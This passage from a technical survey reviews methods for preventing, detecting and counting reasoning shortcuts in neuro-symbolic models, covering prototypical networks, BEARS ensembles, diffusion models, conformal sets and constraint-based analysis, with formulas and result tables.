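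A labelled example can settle a name that the rules leave open. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, designed a method that needs very few of them. It builds on *prototypical networks*, an existing technique for learning categories from a handful of examples. The network turns each image $x$ into an embedding $z$. The *prototype* $\mu_c$ of a concept value $c$ is the average embedding of its labelled examples, and the network classifies an image by its distance from each prototype:

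$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{\exp(-\lVert z - \mu_c \rVert^2)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(-\lVert z - \mu_{c'} \rVert^2)}.$$

If an image is at a squared distance of 1 from the prototype for 4 and 3 from the prototype for 9, and all the other prototypes are far away, the network gives 4 a probability of about 88%.

The training loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{-\log p(c \mid x)}_{\text{labelled images}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathcal{L}_{\text{rules}}}_{\text{other images}}.$$

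In each round, the first part sets aside some of the labelled images, builds the prototypes from the rest, and checks whether the network classifies the held-out images correctly. The second part is a familiar consistency objective, such as the semantic loss. With only one labelled image per concept, no image can be held out, so the label affects training through the position of its prototype.

Andolfi and Giunchiglia worked out how a broken rule changes an embedding. Writing $p_c$ for the probability of value $c$, the gradient is

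$$\nabla_z \mathcal{L}_{\text{rules}} = 2\sum_c \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{rules}}}{\partial p_c}\; p_c \Big(\mu_c - \sum_{c'} p_{c'}\mu_{c'}\Big).$$

The factor $p_c$ gives prototypes near the image the most influence. In the paper's example, the rules are that dogs and cats are mammals, ducks are birds and sharks are fish, and the image shows a dog. The size of the correction is about 2.0 for "dog", 0.3 for "cat", 0.25 for "duck" and 0.0005 for "shark". In the standard network used for comparison, all four corrections were about 1.0 in size, so the rules could push the image towards any animal that satisfied them.

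The prototypes make a difference because they come from labelled images. The network can't label its 4s "9" without moving them away from the labelled image of a 4. The formula alone doesn't explain why the method works. An ordinary classifier with a softmax output, which turns scores into probabilities that add up to 1, has a gradient of the same form but uses freely learned weights in place of prototypes, so it could reinforce a wrong reading in the same way.

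Their guarantee rests on three assumptions. The first is that concepts and some irrelevant style together determine each image, and that both could be recovered from it. The second is that the rules are true and assign one label to every combination of concepts. The third is *separability*, meaning that all images of one concept value lie closest to the same prototype and that different values have different prototypes. Under these assumptions, a few labelled examples remove as many shortcuts as labelling every image in which those concepts occur. If every value has an example, only the correct grounding remains.

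A single labelled image of a 4 lies exactly on the prototype for 4. By separability, every other image of a 4 must be closest to the same prototype, so the network classifies them all as 4. The argument depends mainly on separability, which assumes that the trained network has already sorted the images perfectly and only the names remain to be found.

Andolfi and Giunchiglia added prototypes to several existing systems. The table gives the concept F1 scores for DeepProbLog. For comparison, they pretrained the ordinary network on the same labelled images, plus more than 150 altered copies in the first two tasks.

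| Task | Labelled images | DeepProbLog alone | With pretraining on the labelled images | With prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of two even or two odd digits | 10 | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Patterns of coloured shapes (Kand-Logic) | 9 | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Driving from dashcam images (BDD-OIA) | 126 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

Ten labelled digits nearly eliminated the errors on sums. The semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks improved about as much, to 0.98 and 0.95. On the coloured shapes, most of the gain came from the labelled images, since ordinary pretraining on them did almost as well.

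The dashcam result is much weaker. Annotating the 126 images for 21 concepts required 2,646 yes-or-no answers. The score was 0.16 and varied by about 0.15 between runs. Prototypes reduced collapse from 0.82 to 0.35. The network therefore distinguished far more of the concepts but still got most of them wrong, as one would expect if street scenes don't satisfy separability.

Missing examples also lowered scores. When a concept has no labelled image, the method places its prototype at random near the average of the known ones and relies on the rules to move it to the right place. On the coloured shapes, DeepProbLog's score fell from 0.94 to 0.65 when one concept lacked a labelled image, and to 0.42 when two did. The rules supplied some of the missing names, since 0.42 is still above the 0.25 it scored without any labels, but they did not make up for the lack of a labelled image.

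### Soft prototypes

These systems still need a differentiable loss for each new set of rules, and writing one can be laborious. Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, replaced it with a stored list of solutions. Before training, a solver or a simple program generates combinations of concepts that obey the rules. For each training example, the system keeps several candidates that fit the label, and it regularly proposes changes to them. It scores candidate $c^{(j)}$ by its probability according to the prototypes and turns the scores into weights:

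$$w_j = \frac{p(c^{(j)} \mid x)^{1/\gamma}}{\sum_l p(c^{(l)} \mid x)^{1/\gamma}}.$$

A small value of $\gamma$ concentrates the weight on the best candidate. The weighted candidates give a target probability for each concept, and training moves the network's predictions towards these targets by minimising the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. A second loss trains the network to classify altered copies of the labelled images correctly.

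An image of a 3 and an image of a 7 have the sum 10, which nine pairs of digits could produce. Suppose the prototypes give the first image a probability of 0.6 for 3 and 0.3 for 8, and the second image 0.5 for 7 and 0.2 for 2. The pair (3, 7) then has a probability of 0.30 and the pair (8, 2) has 0.06. If the other candidates are negligible and $\gamma$ is 1, their weights are 0.83 and 0.17. Because the prototypes already gave the correct pair the highest probability, using the sum raises the probability that the first image is a 3 from 0.6 to 0.83, which becomes the network's target.

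When $\gamma$ is 1 and the list contains every solution, this update is the same as the semantic loss update. The new objective therefore adds no information about meaning. Its advantages are that the same code works for any rules whose solutions one can generate, and that training was faster on all three tasks.

Galván-López and colleagues compared four methods over ten runs each. Two searched the valid solutions without prototypes, guided only by the network's own predictions. The other two had one labelled image per concept.

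| Task | Search without prototypes, one candidate | Search without prototypes, several candidates | Prototypes with semantic loss | Soft prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits in even or odd sums | 27.3% | 26.6% | 85.4% | 96.4% |
| Digits in 4×4 Sudoku | 31.8% | 27.1% | 98.8% | 98.6% |
| Shapes and colours in Kand-Logic | not tested | not tested | 91.5% | 90.3% |

The Sudoku task was to decide whether a completed board was valid. The methods without prototypes were right about 75% of the time but identified only around 30% of the digits correctly, compared with 25% for guessing among four digits. Considering more candidates didn't help.

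The evidence on the labelled images is mixed. When Galván-López and colleagues removed the prototype anchor in Sudoku, the F1 score for judging boards fell from 88.5% to 32.0%, and they concluded that the anchor is what ties the symbols to the right digits. But the network still read 90% of the digits correctly. The rules of Sudoku can't have taught it which digit is which, so information from the labelled images was presumably still reaching it in some other way, perhaps through the second loss. The search methods that use no labelled images are therefore the better comparison.

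They haven't yet tried the method on dashcam images, which they name as future work.

### Losses that prevent collapse

Other methods try to avoid using any labelled concepts. *Unifying Self-Supervised Clustering and Energy-Based Models* (2024) addresses the collapse that Verification Learning also had to prevent, in which a network trained only on the rule for addition classifies every image as 0. The paper proposes training the network on the rule and a clustering objective together, so that it must also sort the images into distinct groups.

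The *reconstruction loss* has a similar purpose. It rewards concepts from which a second network can redraw the images. In the example with the sums 4+5=9 and 3+2=5, it would exclude the 24 assignments that give different digits the same value, but leave the 35 wrong ones that keep all four digits distinct.

*Contrastive learning* reaches much the same result without reconstructing the image. It trains the network to give the same concepts to two altered copies of an image, such as a digit shifted slightly left and the same digit shifted slightly right, and different concepts to different images. Marconato and colleagues note that it is easier to train than reconstruction but has no formal guarantee of reducing shortcuts. The alterations also have to preserve the image's meaning, which rules out turning a 6 upside down because it becomes a 9. Batches usually contain several images of the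 same digit, and the loss pushes their concepts apart because it treats them as different images.

Neither loss penalizes a swap, because the second network can learn to redraw the images just as well from the swapped names, and two copies of an image still get the same concepts.

In practice, reconstruction may not even prevent collapse. Andolfi and Giunchiglia tested it and two other remedies on sums of two even or two odd digits. One was an entropy loss, which encourages the network to use all the concept values about equally often. The other was to label every 4 and 9 in the training data. The table shows concept F1 scores.

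| Added to the system | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Entropy | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| Labels for every 4 and 9 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Entropy and labels | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.98 |
| All three | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.95 |
| Prototypes, one label per digit | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

With the reconstruction loss alone, all three systems had a collapse of 0.70, so the loss failed to prevent collapse, which is the one thing it should do. A loss can exclude a bad solution in theory and still be too weak, or too hard to optimise, to steer training away from it.

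Combining the entropy loss with the labels worked very well for two of the systems. The labels fix the names of 4 and 9. The sum of a 4 and another even digit can then identify that digit, and sums with a 9 do the same for the odd digits. The entropy loss discourages the network from ignoring most of the values before this can happen. Neither remedy scored above 0.22 on its own, except for the entropy loss with Logic Tensor Networks, which scored 0.55.

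### Concepts from foundation models

Large models already trained on large collections of images and text are another source of clusters and names. In *The Role of Foundation Models in Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning*, Cunnington, Law and colleagues (2024) took BLIP, a model trained on images paired with text, and fine-tuned it on a few labelled images to answer questions about playing cards, such as "which rank is this?" and "which suit is this?" If BLIP's answer wasn't on the list of valid answers, the system used the one with the closest spelling. A separate program then learned the rules of a card game from the recognised cards and the winner of each round.

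In this game, the highest card in the first player's suit wins. A round with four players has about 6.5 million possible combinations of cards, and one with ten players has about $5.7 \times 10^{16}$, compared with 100 for a pair of digits. That is too many combinations to work backwards from the winner to the cards. Cunnington and colleagues avoided this problem by learning the concepts first and then the rules, which worked better in their experiments than learning both together. Embed2Sym, which had to find the 52 cards as clusters, failed to separate them.

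The meaning of "Jack" in this system comes from the labelled cards and from how people used the word in the text that BLIP learned from. None of the names come from the rules. Harnad proposed something similar, that networks should learn from sensory input together with names.

One can also have a foundation model label the concepts instead of a human annotator, then train a smaller network on its labels. Marconato and colleagues warn that this can introduce a lot of noise, because such models still make mistakes about basic concepts. The models have improved quickly, so the noise may be falling. But if a model regularly mistakes one concept for another, the smaller network will learn the same mistake, and the rules will expose it only if they treat the two concepts differently.

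### When clusters and examples fail

All these methods require the concepts to form clusters in the network's features. Digits do, because two 4s usually look more alike than a 4 and a 7. A dashcam image may contain a pedestrian, a red light and a parked lorry at once, and whole images could easily cluster by weather or time of day instead. Marconato and colleagues similarly point out that prototypes are hard to define for concepts that are entangled with one another or have no clear visual form. A concept such as "dangerous situation", unlike "pedestrian", may have no typical appearance.

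The number of clusters matters too. The method of Topan and colleagues requires exactly one cluster per symbol. If some people write a 7 with a bar and others without, the most natural grouping might have eleven clusters. Topan and colleagues suggest allowing several clusters to share a name, which would also allow finer, more accurate clusters. But this would make the search larger. Eleven clusters that can each take any of ten names have $10^{11}$ possible assignments, compared with 3.6 million for ten clusters with different names. Having too few clusters is a worse problem, because a cluster that contains two digits can't have a correct name.

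Even with perfect clusters, the rules can't determine which cluster stands for which symbol when the symbols are interchangeable. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* identifies two ways this happens. One is that the constraints fall into separate groups with no symbol in common, so symbols can trade places within one group without affecting the others. For example, with the sums 4+5=9 and 3+2=5, one can swap 4 and 5 and leave 3 and 2 alone. The other is a symmetry that applies to all the constraints at once, such as adding five to every digit when only the last digit of the sum matters.

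Labelled examples do help, and if the clusters are perfect, we can work out how many are needed. When only the last digit of the sum counts, two readings remain and they disagree about every digit, so one labelled image of any digit is enough. In the driving task, one labelled image of a pedestrian without a red light is enough to distinguish the correct concepts from the swapped ones. The rules of Sudoku don't show which digit is which, so a system that learned only from completed grids would need labels for eight digits and could infer the ninth by elimination. Rules can therefore greatly reduce the number of labels needed in some tasks, but they don't reduce it at all in others.

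A last resort is to train the network on the rules as usual, then correct the names by comparing its predictions with a few labelled images. If it labels every 4 as an 8 and every 8 as a 4, swapping the two names fixes the error completely. Marconato and colleagues point out that this only works when the network has learned the true concepts under different names, which is unlikely by chance. Renaming can't undo a collapse, because an output that covers two digits, like a cluster that contains both, has no single correct name.

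## The view that models should report ambiguity and people should resolve it

When the rules permit several meanings and nobody can afford enough labels to choose between them, a network can still avoid being confidently wrong. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* proposes this goal, using the example of the network that confuses pedestrians with red lights. If that network reports a red light with full confidence whenever someone crosses the road, a person checking it can't tell that this report is less reliable than its correct reports of green lights. If it instead divides its confidence equally between "pedestrian" and "red light", the car still stops, and the person can see which two concepts not to trust.

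A *shortcut-aware* model is confident and accurate about the concepts that the rules and data determine, and uncertain about the rest. Its label predictions must stay accurate, and it must not depend on expensive concept labels.

The usual measure of success is *calibration error*, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A model that is 90% confident in its concepts and right 40% of the time has a calibration error of 50%. Ordinary systems do badly. On the sums with digits 0 to 4 from the first section, DeepProbLog read about 43% of the digits correctly, with a calibration error of 69%. The calibration error for its sums was only 2%, so its confidence in the sums did not reveal the problem.

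Uncertainty about concepts also carries over to new rules. In the ambulance, a network with swapped concepts predicts "go" with full confidence when there is a pedestrian ahead. A network that assigns 50% probability to each reading of the concepts would assign 50% each to "stop" and "go", and engineers can program the vehicle to stop when confidence is low.

### Training networks to adopt different groundings

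BEARS trains several concept extractors and averages their predictions. It trains them one at a time, and the extractor number $t$ maximises

$$\log p_t(y \mid x; K) \;+\; \gamma_1\, \mathrm{KL}\Big(p_t(C \mid x)\,\Big\|\,\frac{1}{t}\sum_{j=1}^{t} p_j(C \mid x)\Big) \;+\; \gamma_2\, H\big(p_t(C \mid x)\big).$$

The first term is the label likelihood. The second rewards the new extractor for differing from the average of all the extractors so far, including itself. The third rewards it for being uncertain. $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ set the weights.

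Suppose the first extractor reads a scene with a pedestrian as "red light only". If the second does the same, it equals the average and the second term is 0. If it reads the scene as "pedestrian only", the average is an even split and the term is log 2, about 0.69. Both readings give the label "stop", so the difference doesn't reduce label likelihood. On an empty road, only one reading gives the label "go", so an extractor with a different reading would lose label likelihood. The extractors therefore come to differ mainly where the rules allow more than one reading.

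The table shows the calibration error on the digits 0 to 4 before and after adding BEARS to three systems.

| System | Concepts, training sums | Concepts, other sums | Labels, other sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 69% → 37% | 87% → 38% | 92% → 39% |
| Semantic loss | 71% → 38% | 88% → 37% | 95% → 75% |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 70% → 36% | 87% → 32% | 94% → 36% |

An ordinary ensemble, which doesn't push its members towards different concepts, reduced DeepProbLog's first figure only to 64%. BEARS was uncertain about every digit except 0. That is slightly more uncertainty than is warranted if the network reads each image separately, because the sum 0+1=1 then also determines which digit is 1.

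On dashcam images, the error fell from 75% to 14% for the concepts that decide between driving forward and stopping, but only from 84% to 58% across all concepts.

In theory, an ensemble might need one extractor for every grounding that preserves the labels, and there could be an enormous number of these groundings, but five to ten extractors were enough for these improvements. Training time grows in proportion to the number of extractors.

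### Why independent predictions cannot express the ambiguity

Most neuro-symbolic systems predict each concept separately and multiply the probabilities, as the first section did for "pedestrian" and "red light". Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) showed in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* that such a system can almost never be shortcut-aware. This is a reason to average several networks instead of relying on one to give an uncertain prediction.

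In the XOR task, an image of a 1 followed by an image of a 0 has the label 1. Swapping the two digits is a shortcut that gives the same label, so the data can't distinguish the reading (1,0) from (0,1). A shortcut-aware model should give each reading 50%, which means each image has a 50% chance of being a 1. But if the model predicts the two digits independently, all four combinations get 25%, including (1,1) and (0,0), so half the probability goes to the wrong label.

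A less even split doesn't help. If $a$ and $b$ are the probabilities that the first and second images show a 1, then

$$p(1,0)\;p(0,1) \;=\; a(1-b)\,(1-a)b \;=\; p(1,1)\;p(0,0).$$

A network that gives some probability to both readings on the left also gives some to both readings on the right, which produce the wrong label. Only a network that puts all its probability on one reading can get a perfect score. Van Krieken and colleagues trained 20 independent networks on this task. All 20 learned to predict the label, and 11 learned the swap.

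Their theorem also covers other rules. Each true concept vector has a set of vectors that the permitted groundings could turn it into. An independent model can give every vector in this set some probability and still get the label right only if the set consists of every combination of values for some concepts, with the others fixed. For example, if the label is the first of two bits, the first bit is certain and the second can be anything. Van Krieken and colleagues consider such rules meaningless in practice, because they fully determine some concepts and leave the rest unconstrained.

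The driving rule fails this test. A scene with a pedestrian could be labelled "pedestrian only" or "red light only", but a network that treats the two concepts as independent and gives each 50% would also give an empty road 25%. BEARS avoids this problem because an average of several such networks can make predictions in which the concepts are not independent.

Some researchers dispute that independence is to blame. *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2024), an earlier paper by the same group, argued that the assumption pushes networks towards overconfident solutions. Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2025), in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, replied that this analysis had left out examples that break the rule. They used a traffic light whose red and green lights must not both be on, representing each light with an image of a 1 if it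 was on and a 0 if it was off. When they trained on examples that followed the rule and examples that broke it, independent networks learned to recognise each light. A single network with one output for each of the four combinations did worse, because it favoured the same output for all the permitted inputs. When they removed the examples that broke the rule, the independent networks read every input as "both off", even when both lights were on.

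The two results are compatible because this task has no shortcuts for independent networks. The rule is broken only when both lights are on, so the network learns from those examples what a 1 looks like, and every other image must be a 0. Independence helps in this task by ruling out strange groundings. In XOR, two groundings remain, and independence forces the network to settle on one.

Training a network to spread its probability can make it less accurate. Van Krieken and colleagues used a loss that aims for equal probability on every reading that fits the label. With the four-output network, this reduced the calibration error on XOR to 7%, compared with 55% for independent networks. But on the traffic light, the loss aims for one third on each of the three permitted combinations, although other examples show which one is right. A network that predicts the concepts one after another read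 99.9% of the digits correctly with the ordinary loss and 88.8% with this one.

### Revealing the concepts step by step

*Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) introduces a single model that can express these dependencies. The model, NeSyDM, starts with every concept hidden and reveals them gradually, taking into account the ones already revealed. In the XOR example, it could first reveal the left digit as 1 or 0 with equal probability. It can then give the right digit a 100% chance of being 0 if the left is 1, or of being 1 if the left is 0. Each valid reading then has a probability of 50%, while (1,1) and (0,0) have 0%.

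During training, the model draws a concept vector that fits the label, hides some of its values, and learns to restore them. It also learns to predict the label when only some concepts are visible. An entropy term rewards it for covering all the concept vectors that fit the label. At test time, the model draws several concept vectors, computes the label for each, and returns the most frequent label.

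The table compares it with DeepProbLog, alone and with BEARS. The dashcam scores for labels and concepts are F1 scores.

| Task | Method | Labels | Concepts | Concept calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0 to 4 | DeepProbLog | 98.2% | 42.8% | 69.4% |
| | BEARS | 99.2% | 43.3% | 36.8% |
| | NeSyDM | 99.1% | 71.2% | 4.6% |
| Even or odd sums | DeepProbLog | 70.8% | 0.4% | 81.0% |
| | BEARS | 92.0% | 0.5% | 28.8% |
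| | NeSyDM | 98.3% | 20.3% | 2.6% |
| Dashcam images | DeepProbLog | 63.7% | 10.4% | 38.9% |
| | BEARS | 60.8% | 19.3% | 16.0% |
| | NeSyDM | 61.7% | 18.5% | 18.9% |

(The dashcam figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones, since DeepProbLog's own calibration error differs so much between the two papers.)

NeSyDM is clearly better on the digits, while BEARS is slightly better calibrated on real images. Much of NeSyDM's advantage on the digits depends on how the entropy term is calculated. The version in the table considers only concept vectors that fit the label, which requires the rules to be in a form that a program can search efficiently. A simpler version, which ignores the label, had a calibration error of 37.9% on the digits 0 to 4, no better than BEARS. The dashcam result uses the simpler version.

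The higher concept accuracy may partly be a by-product of uncertainty. A model that chooses evenly among three readings will pick the right one about a third of the time, whereas a model that always uses a shortcut never will. NeSyDM hadn't learned the digits well enough to handle sums outside the training set, where its label accuracy was 28% for the digits 0 to 4 and close to zero for the even or odd sums.

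If the ambiguity comes entirely from symmetries of the rules, there is a simpler method. Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf (2026), in *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference*, take one trained network and average its predictions over all the relabellings that leave the labels unchanged:

$$\bar{p}(c \mid x) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} p(g^{-1}c \mid x),$$

where $G$ is the set of relabellings. In their test, the label showed only whether a digit was 0, one of 1 and 2, or one of 3, 4 and 5. If the network is certain that an image shows a 4, averaging changes this to one third each for 3, 4 and 5. It leaves the label probabilities exactly as they were, and a 0 stays a 0. The calibration error on the ambiguous digits fell from 0.588 to 0.013, compared with 0.102 for BEARS and 0.021 for NeSyDM after ten times as much training.

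But Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf gave their method the correct set of relabellings, while BEARS and NeSyDM had to find the ambiguity through training. Averaging over one-to-one relabellings also misses some shortcuts, such as reading rooks as queens in the chess task.

### Sets that contain the right concepts

A probability of 50% can be hard for users to interpret, and the methods above don't guarantee that it is accurate. The method in *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) instead returns a set of possible concept vectors and a set of possible labels. It uses *conformal prediction*, a general technique for building sets that contain the right answer with a chosen probability.

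Suppose people have labelled the concepts in 99 images that the network didn't train on. Each image gets a score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the true answer, so less probable answers score higher. The 90th smallest score becomes the threshold. For a new image, the network reports the set of all answers that score no higher than the threshold. If the new image comes from the same source as the others, its true answer is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores, so it has a 90% chance of being in the set. This holds however badly calibrated the network is, but a bad network produces large sets.

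The COCOCO method builds one set for concepts and one for labels, then removes whatever has no match under the rules. For two digits and their sum, suppose the concept set is (3,4), (3,9) and (8,4), and the label set is 7 and 8. Only (3,4) adds up to a number in the label set, so the method keeps that pair and the sum 7. Bortolotti and colleagues proved that one such pass is always enough.

If the rules are correct, this step removes the true concepts only when the label set misses the true label. So with a 10% chance of error in each set, the final concept set contains the true concepts at least 80% of the time. On a chest X-ray task, DeepProbLog's single best guess for the whole list of symptoms was right 47% of the time. COCOCO returned an average of 2.9 candidates, which included the right one 83% of the time. An earlier method that revises only the label set reached 91%, but it returned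 an average of 5.3 candidates, and many of them contradicted its labels.

The results are less useful when the network has learned a shortcut. On the even or odd sums, the concept set initially contained all 100 pairs of digits. The rules reduced it to about 12, and the correct pair was among them 90% of the time. No pairs had been excluded before that step, so these 12 are all the pairs that add up to one of the predicted sums, and the network's reading of the individual digits contributed nothing.

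The guarantee also requires images with labelled concepts, which are used to set the threshold. Bortolotti and colleagues set aside a fifth of their test data for this. The guarantee holds only on average across all images like those in the labelled sample, so even with a 90% guarantee, results could be much worse for pedestrians at night.

### Asking people for labels

Uncertainty can show which labels are worth collecting. In *active learning*, a program repeatedly selects the example likely to be most informative, and a person labels it. A common choice is the concept with the highest entropy. A yes-or-no concept at 50% has an entropy of 0.69, and one at 95% has an entropy of 0.20, so the program would select the first.

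This fails when a network has confidently learned a shortcut, because its wrong concepts have low entropy and the program is unlikely to select questions about them. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* tested this on patterns of coloured shapes, starting with ten labelled red squares. With questions selected using BEARS, concept accuracy passed 90% after 50 answers. With questions selected using DeepProbLog's own confidence, accuracy levelled off at around 75%, as it did with random questions.

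Concept labels are the most direct remedy for shortcuts, but they remain expensive even when a program chooses well which ones to request. Labels from a foundation model cost less, but their errors do more harm under active learning. It requests labels for the concepts that the rules don't determine, where the rules are least likely to reveal a wrong label.

For a network that processes the whole scene at once, the shortcut count by Marconato and colleagues implies that people would have to label every combination of concepts that leads to the same decision as another. The dashcam task has 21 yes-or-no concepts, which give about two million combinations, although most never occur on a road. Networks that process each object separately need far fewer labels, because what they learn about a pedestrian in one scene applies to every other scene.

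### Whether reporting ambiguity is enough

The main objection to this view is that a model can report its ambiguity perfectly and still have the wrong concept of a pedestrian. BEARS, for example, almost halved the calibration error on the digits 0 to 4 but raised concept accuracy by only half a percentage point. Averaging over symmetries can even lower concept accuracy, because it replaces the correct predictions of a network that happened to learn the right digits with guesses. In the XOR experiment, nine of the 20 independent networks had learned the correct digits, and a shortcut-aware model would have lost those correct predictions.

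Supporters can reply that nobody could have picked out those nine networks without labelled digits. Someone who used one of the 20 at random would have had a 55% chance of getting every digit wrong, with no warning. Whether a warning is better than a random choice depends on how harmful a mistake would be and whether anyone is available to respond. A doctor can look again at an X-ray with three possible readings, but a moving car can't wait for an answer, so its designers have to decide in advance how it should handle ambiguity.

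The warnings are also imperfect. On the even or odd sums, BEARS read fewer than 1% of the digits correctly and had a calibration error of about 29%, so it was about 29% confident in readings that were almost always wrong. An ensemble can report only the ambiguity that its members represent, and if they all learn the same shortcut, it will be as overconfident as a single network.

The best argument for this view is that it makes the other remedies easier to use. In the driving task, one labelled image of a pedestrian can expose the swap, but nobody has a reason to label that image if the network predicts red lights with high confidence.

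## How much ambiguity real rule sets leave

Optimists and sceptics agree that rules fix a concept's meaning when only one grounding fits them. They disagree about how often this happens with the rules people use in practice. For a given task, one can check whether only one grounding fits before training, by searching for the groundings that satisfy the rules.

### Counting groundings with a program

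*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) introduced rsbench, a collection of eight tasks. Three involve sums or equations of handwritten digits. Three involve logic: random formulas over handwritten bits, patterns of coloured shapes, and CLE4EVR, which is about whether objects in a 3D scene match. The last two are driving tasks, BDD-OIA with real dashcam images and SDD-OIA with computer-generated scenes that have the same concepts and rules.

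A program draws the SDD-OIA scenes, so researchers can test a trained network under new rules. Bortolotti and colleagues used the program to build the ambulance scenario. DeepProbLog's F1 score for the driving actions fell from 0.80 under the ordinary rules to 0.62 under the emergency rules.

These tasks were chosen because they all have shortcuts, so we can't use them to estimate how common shortcuts are in general, but they can show which kinds of rules leave a lot of ambiguity.

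The formula for the number of shortcuts covers every map the network could learn, and there are usually too many to list. The suite's countrss tool instead describes a map as a grid of yes-or-no entries, such as "a true 0 becomes a predicted 1". It then builds a logical formula requiring that every true value has one predicted value and that every training example gets the right label. Each solution of this logical formula is a map that fits. Counting the solutions is a standard problem called *model counting*, and good programs for it already exist, including approximate ones for large tasks.

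Bortolotti and colleagues counted the possible maps from true bits to predicted bits for two rules on three bits, AND (true when all three bits are 1) and XOR. They assumed that each predicted bit depends on a different true bit. There are 3! = 6 ways to pair the bits, and for each pair the network can keep the value, invert it, always output 0 or always output 1. That makes 6 × 4³ = 384 possible maps, of which the following numbers fit the labels.

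| Training data | AND | XOR |
|---|---|---|
| One example | 48 if its label is 1, 336 if it is 0 | 192 |
| All eight combinations | 6 | 24 |

These totals include the intended map. When the data include all eight combinations of the bits, the six maps for AND differ only in the order of the bits, so there are no shortcuts if each bit is tied to its own image. XOR also permits inverting any two of the bits, which gives four times as many maps.

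For an extractor that reads all three bits together, the ranking is reversed. The product formula gives 7⁷ = 823,543 maps for AND and 65,536 for XOR.

The tool can count shortcuts only for networks that keep the concepts separate. Marconato and colleagues note that for networks that mix concepts freely, the formula would be far too large for current solvers. A low count therefore doesn't guarantee that such a network has few shortcuts. The tool also can't handle BDD-OIA, the only task with real photographs of roads.

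### Naming as a constraint puzzle

Akihiro Takemura, Katsumi Inoue and Masaaki Nishino, in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, ask whether a task allows any wrong grounding. They treat grounding as a *constraint satisfaction problem*, which means giving each unknown a value so that all the constraints hold. Here the unknowns are the network's outputs and the values are the concept names. They mostly assume that each name belongs to exactly one output. As in He and Li's analysis, the network has already sorted the images correctly and only the names are missing.

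Their main example has four outputs, which we can call A, B, C and D, and four names, 0, 1, 2 and 3. The constraints are that A and D add up to 3, and so do B and C. The intended names are A=0, B=1, C=2 and D=3. Only 0+3 and 1+2 make 3, so A and D must take one of these pairs and B and C the other. There are two ways to assign the pairs and two ways to order each pair, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 one-to-one maps: the intended one and seven shortcuts.

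Suppose somebody now reveals that B is 1. Then C must be 2, and A and D must be 0 and 3 in one order or the other, so two maps remain. (The paper's introduction gives four, but its appendix gives two. Four would be right if several outputs could have the same name, in which case there would be 16 maps to start with.)

A quick test for ambiguity is to swap two names and check whether the constraints still hold. In this example, swapping 1 and 2 gives another valid map. Takemura and colleagues call a set of constraints *discriminative* if swapping two names never turns one valid map into another. If a task has a single one-to-one solution, its constraints are discriminative, because a swap that kept the map valid would produce a second solution.

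But a task can be discriminative and still have shortcuts. Their counterexample has three outputs and the names 0, 1 and 2. Each output must be one more than the output before it, going back to 0 after 2. Swapping any two names breaks a constraint, but shifting all three around the cycle does not, so 0, 1, 2 can become 1, 2, 0 or 2, 0, 1. A traffic light that always changes from green to amber to red and back to green has the same problem. If the rules state only this order, a network could call green "amber", amber "red" and red "green". Testing the rules by swapping pairs of colours would not reveal this shortcut.

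Testing only swaps of two names takes far fewer checks than testing every rearrangement. Ten names have 45 possible swaps but 3,628,799 possible rearrangements. Takemura and colleagues leave open which conditions would guarantee a single solution.

### The cost of checking and repairing

When there is no simple condition to test, a program has to search for shortcuts. Takemura and colleagues write the constraints in a logic programming language, exclude the intended map, and use a solver to look for any other map that satisfies the constraints. If the solver finds none, the task has no shortcuts.

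One wrong map is enough to prove that a task is ambiguous, and checking it is quick, but proving that no wrong map exists can require ruling out an enormous number of candidates. Deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is *coNP-complete*, as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution. Counting the shortcuts is *#P-complete*, as hard as counting a formula's solutions. These results describe the worst case, but on the rsbench tasks the solver took about half a second or less.

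The repair algorithm repeats the search. Each time it finds a wrong map, it picks an output that the map misnames and fixes that output to its intended name. In the example with four outputs, it might find the map that swaps B and C, fix B to 1, then find the map that swaps A and D, and fix A to 0. If there are $k$ shortcuts, it needs at most $k$ rounds, though it may fix more outputs than necessary. Finding the smallest repair is NP-hard when each candidate constraint can fix several outputs at once.

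However, fixing an output to its intended name amounts to labelling a concept. The algorithm shows where labels are needed, but somebody has to know the right answer. Takemura and colleagues therefore also ask how many such answers it takes to identify the intended map. If there are $r$ names and $k+1$ maps that fit, the number of questions $q$ needed in the worst case satisfies

$$\lceil \log_r (k+1) \rceil \;\le\; q \;\le\; |\Delta|,$$

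where $\Delta$ is the set of outputs on which the maps disagree. The lower limit holds because one answer has only $r$ possible values, so it can't always cut the list to less than $1/r$ of its length. In the example, the limits are 2 and 4, and two questions are enough if they concern different pairs.

Sudoku needs eight labels. Its limits are 6 and 9, since $\log_9 362{,}880$ is about 5.8. The number needed is close to the lower limit only when one answer determines several names, which requires rules that connect those names.

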